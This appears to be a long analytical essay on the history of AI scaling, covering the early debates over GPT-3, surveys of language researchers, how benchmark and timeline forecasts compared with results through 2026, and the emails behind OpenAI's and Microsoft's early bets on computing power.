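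In the post, nostalgebraist also questioned whether few-shot learning was really learning. On one chart, GPT-3's score on a set of language tests rose when the prompt included one solved example, then stayed nearly flat as more were added. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what anyone who can add would learn from the fiftieth. They gave little space to a result that nostalgebraist found much more remarkable. The researchers had told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it used the word correctly in a new sentence. Tests of this kind had been hard for earlier language programs. GPT-3 passed all six, but nobody had tried a larger sample.

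Nostalgebraist did not doubt the curve, writing in the comments that a simple extrapolation from earlier models would suggest better text prediction at GPT-3's size, and calling the trend in the loss remarkably smooth. But on many tests, the few-shot scores had levelled off or were too noisy to show a trend. One commenter suspected hindsight, because nostalgebraist had made no definite prediction in advance. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had now confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that larger models would gain more general and impressive abilities. Kokotajlo and nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued, but disagreed about whether a successful test of a familiar prediction was exciting.

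In *GPT-3 paper review*, a post on a programmers' forum, another reader called the GPT-3 paper disappointing because it was long but left out practical details, such as how OpenAI had spread the model across many machines.

In December 2020 the GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The award makes it unlikely that the whole field was scornful, although a small committee chooses the winners, and by then people had been sharing samples of GPT-3's writing for months. According to Gwern, researchers were now rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along.

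By contrast, *To Dissect an Octopus* records that ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, had given its award for best thematic paper that summer to an argument that models like GPT-3 cannot learn meaning.

### Would the curves bend?

Later evidence bears more directly on this objection than on the other two. The loss results for GPT-3 and GPT-4 showed that anyone who had expected the gains to fade by GPT-3's size, including Gwern, was wrong.

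Few critics had put this in writing, however. Brooks worried that the required computing power would become unaffordable, which could happen even if the scaling trend held perfectly. He was right that rising costs would put the largest models out of reach of universities. But he also called scaling an unsustainable way to make progress, and a few companies kept scaling for years.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 could not disprove one version of the objection, that developers will run out of useful text. Sutton now makes this argument. Many laboratories use models or programs to generate extra training data, but on the Sequoia Capital podcast he calls this a big mistake, because any program that generates data describes a far smaller world than the real one. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, adds that people still have to decide which generated data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck.

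### Would a lower loss bring understanding?

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which won the ACL prize, argues from principle that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". It defines form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A language model sees only form during training, and more text gives it only more form, so on this view no amount of scaling can teach it meaning.

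Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns well enough to cut in and impersonate one of them. It can handle small talk. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear with only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot work out useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

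No experiment can overturn Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. If meaning requires a link to intentions that text does not contain, a model that answers every question correctly still lacks it. Their story about the octopus and the bear can be tested, because it implies that a system trained on text will fail when it has to deal with something new. The models did much better than the story suggests. GPT-3 solved sums that were not in its training text, and PaLM solved more than half of a set of maths problems written in everyday language. One could reply on Bender and Koller's behalf that an octopus with a few islanders' messages has far less to learn from than a model trained on much of the internet, where people have described bears and sticks at length. But that would mean the amount of text matters, which is what the advocates of scaling had said.

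ChatGPT is a poor test of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. The paper is about systems trained only to predict strings of text, and ChatGPT also learned from people's judgements of its answers. The argument doesn't cover models trained on images either. A defender of the paper can therefore accept nearly everything that today's chatbots do and still hold its conclusion, but that conclusion then applies to very few of the systems people use.

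Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for questions that GPT-3 got wrong and published examples in *MIT Technology Review* (Marcus and Davis 2020). In one, a lawyer needs something to wear to court, and the prompt mentions that the lawyer's bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 has the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are. GPT-3 answers, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus had already reported the same failure in GPT-2, so making the model more than 100 times larger had not fixed it.

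These prompts are a little unfair, because GPT-3's task was to continue a text, and a story that mentions a lawyer's bathing suit just before a court date could well be a comedy. Still, a user who wanted advice would have got a bad answer, and loss curves did not show when that would change. Chatbots now handle questions like these easily, and some of that improvement must come from tuning as well as scale. Marcus still holds the broader position that such systems do not reliably combine parts into a whole, and he applied it to image generators as recently as 2025.

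Two other prominent sceptics objected less to neural networks than to the idea that text prediction would be enough. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was known for comparing intelligence to a cake, with learning from raw data as the cake itself and other kinds of training as the icing and the cherry. Gwern took GPT-3 as a sign that learning from raw data was making progress. LeCun did not think that text alone would produce intelligence, and in October 2020 he compared scaling up language models to building higher-flying aeroplanes to reach the moon.

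François Chollet, a researcher at Google, objected to how progress was being measured. In 2019 he had defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because a developer with enough data can get a high score on almost any single task. By that standard, a curve on which every small improvement takes several times more data is not obviously good news. Brooks had made a similar point about children, who need only a handful of examples where a network may need millions. Better scores on familiar tests do not answer this objection. GPT-3's use of the made-up word "farduddle" after a single definition is more relevant, though the model had already been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

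### Was it worth doing?

A critic could accept the scaling laws' projections and still oppose larger models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big is too big, and urged developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before starting. They also wanted developers to choose and document their training text carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and the field to pursue research that did not depend on ever larger models. They called language models stochastic parrots because, in their view, the models string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. They worried that readers would mistake fluent text for the words of someone who meant them, and that models would absorb the prejudices of the people who write most on the internet.

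In 2020, Gwern responded to complaints about cost and carbon by arguing that GPT-3, at roughly $5 million in computing, was cheap compared with big science projects, and that academics who wanted smaller models were envious. The comparison is reasonable, but accusing critics of envy doesn't answer their complaints. The success of the scaling curves does little to settle the dispute, since correctly projecting that larger models will work doesn't show that they are worth the money and emissions. If anything, that success made the question more urgent, because spending and emissions would have been limited if scaling had failed.

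DeepMind's work on Chinchilla bore on part of the dispute by showing that some of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were too big for their training budgets. But the remedy was to train on more text, and a larger body of text is harder to choose and document with the care that Bender and colleagues recommended.

### What 327 language researchers said

All of these arguments come from people who chose to publish their opinions. The best evidence from the period on what other researchers thought is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey that a group based mostly at New York University ran in May and June 2022, just after PaLM and about six months before ChatGPT. It asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

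Respondents considered the strong claim that, with any amount of computing power and data that might exist this century, scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem" in NLP. They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or decline to take a side.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
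| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The survey did not ask about the loss curves, so the 17% does not measure how many respondents believed in them. Someone could expect scaling to bring enormous progress for decades and still disagree with the statement, because a single important problem that needed a new idea would make it false. More respondents, 57%, agreed with the milder statement that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. So a typical respondent thought that scaling had achieved something important, that it would not be enough on its own, and that the field was overdoing it.

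The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The results cover only the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, out of 480 who finished the survey. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Nearly three quarters worked in academia. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, while China's share was 3% of the sample and 9% of the membership. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

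It is unclear whether the sample's makeup raised or lowered the 17%. Having too many Americans may have made the sample more favourable to scaling than the field was, because Americans were twice as likely as Europeans to think that a text-only model could understand language, and people who thought so were more likely to agree about scaling. Having few people from industry could have made it less favourable. But only a very large bias could have reduced a majority to 17%.

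The gap between 17% and 47% was the largest in the survey. Part of it probably arose because respondents chose among five ranges, and someone with no idea is likely to pick the middle one, which pulls the average towards 50%. The guesses about benchmarks and other disciplines were also pulled towards 50%, and those about other disciplines were off by nearly as much.

A pull towards the middle cannot fully explain these errors, because respondents also misjudged statements on which the field was evenly divided. Half of them thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, and 51% thought the same of other built-in expert knowledge. A pull towards the middle would have made guesses about these statements more accurate, but the average guesses were at least 12 points too low. When asked where the most influential advances of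 the next decade would come from, respondents most often chose better ways of formulating problems, although they expected hardware and data to be the most popular answer. Throughout this part of the survey, Michael and colleagues found that researchers overestimated their peers' enthusiasm for scale and underestimated their enthusiasm for linguistics.

In May 2022, Gwern complained that scaling was still a minority view and that its opponents had convinced themselves that they were the powerless minority. The survey supports this, at least for language researchers. One likely reason for the mistake is that a few companies produced the most visible work. 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms already had too much influence over the field. Those who thought firms had too much influence also tended to think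 the field focused too much on scale. A researcher who judged the field by its most famous papers would have overestimated support for scaling, because training the next large model required a lot of money but not the agreement of most researchers.

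## How did explicit forecasts of AI progress turn out?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress between 2016 and 2025 underestimated it. The largest errors were in mathematics, where AI beat some forecasts by decades. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy, and a few famous predictions greatly overestimated the speed of progress.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards people for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four standard tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt had helped create two of the tests, MATH and MMLU.

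For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles someone can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles; the answer is seven. A model gets credit only if its final answer is exactly right. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model scored 6.9% on the full test.

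MMLU is more a test of knowledge, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in school and professional subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that GPT-3 got 43.9%, while people recruited online got 34.5% and guessing would get 25%. They estimated that experts would get about 90%.

The other two tests were recognising actions in short videos and labelling pictures that someone has altered to fool the network.

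| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

Forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, that day. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. The timing does little to excuse the forecasters, who expected only 21% by June 2023 and did not expect models to pass 50% until 2025.

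Low pay doesn't explain the error either, although the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Hypermind's software may have contributed to the error, since it limited how much uncertainty participants could express.

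On MATH, a scaling curve would have made the forecast worse. Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores rose so slowly with model size that reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters. Minerva passed 50% with 540 billion, which is some 10^23 times fewer. The extrapolation assumed that developers would keep using the same methods, and Google changed them:

- Google started with PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics.
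- Minerva wrote out its working before giving an answer. This had lowered the scores of the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.
- Minerva solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added about 17 points.

By comparison, Steinhardt (2022) notes in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* that making Minerva nearly nine times larger added only about 7 points. Hendrycks and colleagues had correctly written that better scores would require new algorithms. But Steinhardt, one of those colleagues, was surprised in 2021 when forecasters predicted a score of more than 50% by 2025.

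DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's recipe accounts for about 7 of the 10 points by which forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher had already exceeded the forecast in December 2021, with 60%. Chinchilla, which used the corrected recipe, then reached 67.5% with about the same training compute.

### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, after an hour's exercise with his research group. The group listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how many points each would add. They also looked at the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by 2.9 points a month. At that rate scores would reach 85% by June 2023, but progress on a new test usually slows after the first big gain. Steinhardt noted that he had underestimated progress before, and he raised his forecast slightly to bring it closer to the one on Metaculus, a public forecasting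 site.

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

These misses were much smaller. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell near the middle of Steinhardt's predicted range. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but again far underestimated progress on MMLU, where GPT-4 had set the record. One forecaster commented that he had skipped the MMLU question in another tournament because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Most forecasters had no such access and were predicting results that a laboratory already had.

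The improvement on MATH is slightly overstated. The paper that set the record also described a way of picking the best of a model's answers that would have added about 10 points, but the contest did not allow the training data it relied on. With that method, the result would have been close to 80%, and all three forecasts would have been too low.

Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had correctly expected scale to be the main source of gains on MMLU. On MATH, he had identified most of the improvements but had forgotten that developers would also train larger models on more text.

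### Surveys of researchers

The 2022 survey of language researchers asked what they believed about scaling. Other surveys asked a wider group of machine-learning researchers to predict dates for AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked authors from two leading conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Later surveys repeated the question or asked a similar one.

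| Survey | Respondents | Year by which they gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The target in the 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), was easier because machines only had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

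The forecast date moved by one year between the first survey and the third, although GPT-2, GPT-3, PaLM and DALL-E 2 all appeared in that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it moved by 13 years over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The published scaling curves and research models had hardly changed the average researcher's expectations, but a product that everyone could use seems to have done so.

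The dates are not very reliable, because they depended on how the question was asked. When the 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, the answer was 2116. Respondents who had to name the year with a 50% chance put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who had to give the chance for particular years put them 34 years away. A change in the answers to the same question is better evidence, though different people answered each time. Zhang and colleagues questioned 49 of the 2016 respondents again, and the group's date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance.

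Answers about particular tasks are easier to check. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match people at translation by 2024, at writing school essays by 2026 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. ChatGPT could write passable school essays by the end of 2022.

In 2019 researchers expected AI to write a bestseller in 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. (Zhang and colleagues average the answers differently, which puts the 2016 forecast at 2059.) They also expected AI to succeed in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, 29 years earlier than before. Most answered in autumn 2019, after GPT-2 and before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with Transformers may have changed their minds about writing. So researchers had noticed that language models were improving, but this did not change when they expected machines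 to surpass people at everything.

The reverse happened after ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of only one year, but their date for AI doing every task came 13 years closer. These changes are hard to reconcile, and the overall date may reflect the general mood in the field more than careful estimation.

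The surveys barely covered image generation. Their tasks included labelling and grouping pictures but not generating one from a caption, so they contain no forecast to compare with DALL-E 2.

Researchers did not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Their 2016 answers implied that about four of the tasks would be achieved by the start of 2022. Zhang and colleagues counted two, a difference that could be due to chance. Both came earlier than forecast. A program beat top poker players in 2019, two years early, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games in 2020, about 13 years early. But the task that respondents had expected first, beating the best human players at Angry Birds by about 2020, was not one of the two. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later attempt to grade the 2016 forecasts, also marks telephone banking and fluent translation as not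 yet achieved, though the researchers had expected them by 2022 and 2023. By the article's own account, such grading is subjective.

### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with excellent records at predicting events, mostly in politics and world affairs. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with specialists in AI and other fields for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade those who disagreed, then forecast again.

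In the first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that no model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, but Minerva had reached 50% around the time they were answering. The AI experts avoided this mistake, though Steinhardt points out that they may have heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the later stage, but apparently not by enough. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th-percentile forecasts, the chances were 15% and 30%.

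The institute scored the tournament in 2025. It looked up how likely each group had thought the results that AI had actually reached by the middle of that year:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' larger error on AI doesn't suggest that they were worse forecasters in general. Assuming that next year will look much like this one works well for world affairs but badly for a technology that is speeding up.

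### Did the curves help?

Two well-known forecasts relied on scaling much more directly. The first was *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to know when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method had three main steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and use it to guess how large a comparable neural network would have to be.
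2. Use scaling results to estimate how much data, and so how much compute, it would take to train that network. As alternatives, estimate the computation in one human lifetime of learning, or in the whole of evolution.
3. Project when somebody could afford that much compute, as chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow.

Estimates for the second step ran from about 10^24 operations, based on a human lifetime, to about 10^41, based on evolution. Scaling laws give no way to choose among these estimates, so most of the forecast rested on Cotra's judgement. Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance of such AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, and now thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough to reach it.

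Nobody can score Cotra's median forecast yet, but she had moved it by ten years before ChatGPT came out, while the surveyed researchers had moved theirs by one. Thinking in terms of compute at least made her quicker to change her mind, though she still expected too little later on. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviews predictions she made in January 2026 for the rest of the year. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low.

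The second forecast was *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended the importance of GPT-3 the year before. He described a wave of hype around chatbots, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and systems that worked through problems in many written steps. All of this came true more than a year after he wrote it. Some of his other predictions were too slow. He had AI matching expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta had a program playing at about that level in November 2022. Others went too far, such as the internet splitting into separate ideological territories, each with its own AI-driven propaganda and censorship.

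The parts of Kokotajlo's story that came true were mostly about what larger models could do and what companies would pay for them, and someone who takes scaling seriously ought to be better at predicting those things. But it is one story by one author, and people remember it because it did well. Scaling curves seem to have helped forecasters who used them as a reason to expect broad, continuing progress, as Kokotajlo did, and as Finnveden did with average test scores. The curves could be badly wrong when used to predict a score on one hard test, as they were on MATH.

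### Have forecasters learned?

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

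In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this alone does not prove the panel wrong. The experts also differed a good deal from the median. A quarter had put the chance at 50% or more by 2030, and another quarter at 10% or less.

The forecasts in a December 2024 survey are harder to excuse (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). More than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem of this kind. AI did so in 2026, 28 years earlier than that and less than two years after the survey. The median in the 2023 survey was about 2050, so researchers had not become more optimistic about mathematics in the year that reasoning models arrived.

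Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, made the same mistake. Todd had given a Millennium problem a 7% chance of falling by the end of 2027. His article compares this and other forecasts with what had happened by October 2026:

| What | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
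| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

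On both tests, Todd had expected more than most of the panel did. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Anyone who expected the advances leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and a model that has just made the first step may soon make the second.

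The first reason also connects the five failures in the table, because they all depend on whether the faster trend continued. If it had faded, the cautious forecasters would have looked wise on every row. Todd also chose the forecasts himself, and he covers a period of unusually fast AI progress. Still, the faster trend was already visible when he and the panel made their forecasts in 2025, and most of them gave it too little weight. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of that year.

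### Forecasts that were right, or too fast

Other forecasts from the same period overestimated progress. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years, in April 2025. They considered 2027 the most likely year but thought a later date was more likely than not. The scenario had AI solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of 2025. The team reported in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the best score by then was 74.5%, barely above the forecast's starting point of 72%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%.

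Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close to the results on most of the other tests in that survey. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so predicting next year's scores accurately may be weak evidence of being right about the longer run.

According to Todd, events have since moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, making it slightly too fast but still one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

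Forecasters in earlier years did not always underestimate AI progress, either. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) analysed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. An earlier analysis of such forecasts had found weak evidence that they predicted faster progress than occurred.

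Individual predictions in the news have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses, all of which expected progress too soon. The oldest was Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. The other three were that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions it can find, so its results reflect the record of famous people more than that of forecasters in general.

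Forecasters did best on the wider economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. The economy has not changed as fast as AI's results in mathematics, so even a correct forecast of those results could have led someone to expect too much economic change.

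## Why did OpenAI and Microsoft bet on scale?

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, so the published laws cannot explain either decision. The laws do help explain why OpenAI trained a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and why some of the people who developed them left to found Anthropic.

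| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever estimates that the company's goal will take up to $10 billion of hardware |
| December 2017 | Baidu publishes its scaling curves |
| January 2018 | Microsoft executives doubt that OpenAI is near a breakthrough |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes its scaling laws |
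| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| December 2020 | Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion |

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, argued that they had betrayed its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case made public many emails that executives wrote before anyone knew how the bet would turn out, which makes them better evidence than later interviews. But GeekWire, whose reporter went through more than 200 of the documents, warns that Musk's side chose them to support his claims. OpenAI also published its own selection to support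 its defence.

### OpenAI's case for more hardware

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He wrote that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he was telling Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." OpenAI (2024) released both emails.

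Sutskever bet on scale because engineering had changed. Previously, a laboratory with a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not run a single large one quickly, so Google had only a small advantage and a university group could compete. By 2017, engineers could join hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) to run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Money could now buy a bigger experiment, and Sutskever thought that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

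A month later he sent Musk a plan. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000. He wanted to buy 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million, and then increase spending exponentially from year to year. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever people can.

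Sutskever argued for the plan from history rather than from a fitted curve. He said breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster computers would bring new breakthroughs within reach. He compared a slow computer to a particle accelerator too small for physicists to learn anything about the universe. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had the hardware. Sutton made a similar argument two years later in *The Bitter Lesson*.

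OpenAI spent heavily because it believed hardware was important. It was right about that, but Sutskever expected results years too early. He thought that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By July 2020 AI had done none of the first three, and most people did not use a convincing chatbot until ChatGPT.

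### Dota 2

In its timeline, OpenAI traces its need for billions of dollars to *Dota 2*, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI trained a program to play it by self-play, in which the program practises against copies of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that each extra day of training made the program stronger and harder to trick. In August it beat the world's best players at a simplified one-on-one version. He had already warned that the full game would require each experiment to be at least ten times larger.

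In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, OpenAI's Szymon Sidor said most of the work on its *Dota 2* bots was engineering, using algorithms the team already had. The project was therefore an early lesson in scale for OpenAI, but about games rather than language. In January 2018, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk a three-year plan for custom chips, a huge data centre and a much larger staff. The software method he called credible was self-play.

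The plan needed more money than donors were likely to give. Musk agreed that it did, but thought OpenAI could not raise the money. He proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and left in February 2018 after OpenAI's leaders refused. That December he wrote to them, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," and said that even several hundred million dollars would be too little.

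That same month Altman sent Musk an update in which language was one project among several. He planned a last *Dota 2* tournament and demonstrations of a robot hand, and hoped OpenAI's language work would produce short stories and a good dialogue program in 2019. He also mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. OpenAI published these emails to show that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit company, so it had a reason to pick ones that stress the cost of computing. But Sutskever asked for more GPUs in 2017, and he could not have written that request with a lawsuit in mind.

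### Microsoft turns OpenAI down

Microsoft first wanted OpenAI as a prestigious customer for Azure, its business of renting out computers over the internet. Amazon's rival service, AWS, was among the donors when OpenAI launched in December 2015, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. The next year Microsoft won OpenAI's business by offering about $50 million in free computing over three years. An internal presentation listed the benefits as "thought leadership", a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPUs, and access to new developers and start-ups.

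OpenAI soon wanted more. Altman wrote to Nadella in August 2017 that the full version of *Dota 2* would need computing worth about $300 million at Azure's list prices, and that OpenAI could pay for only part of it. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes the discussion that followed among Microsoft's executives, which lasted until January 2018:

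- Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he noted that it was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or other customers.
- Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough towards AGI.
- Jason Zander, a cloud executive, had called the cost a non-starter. His worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS, criticise Azure, and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

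Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a supplier of interchangeable GPUs. OpenAI took the *Dota 2* project to Google instead.

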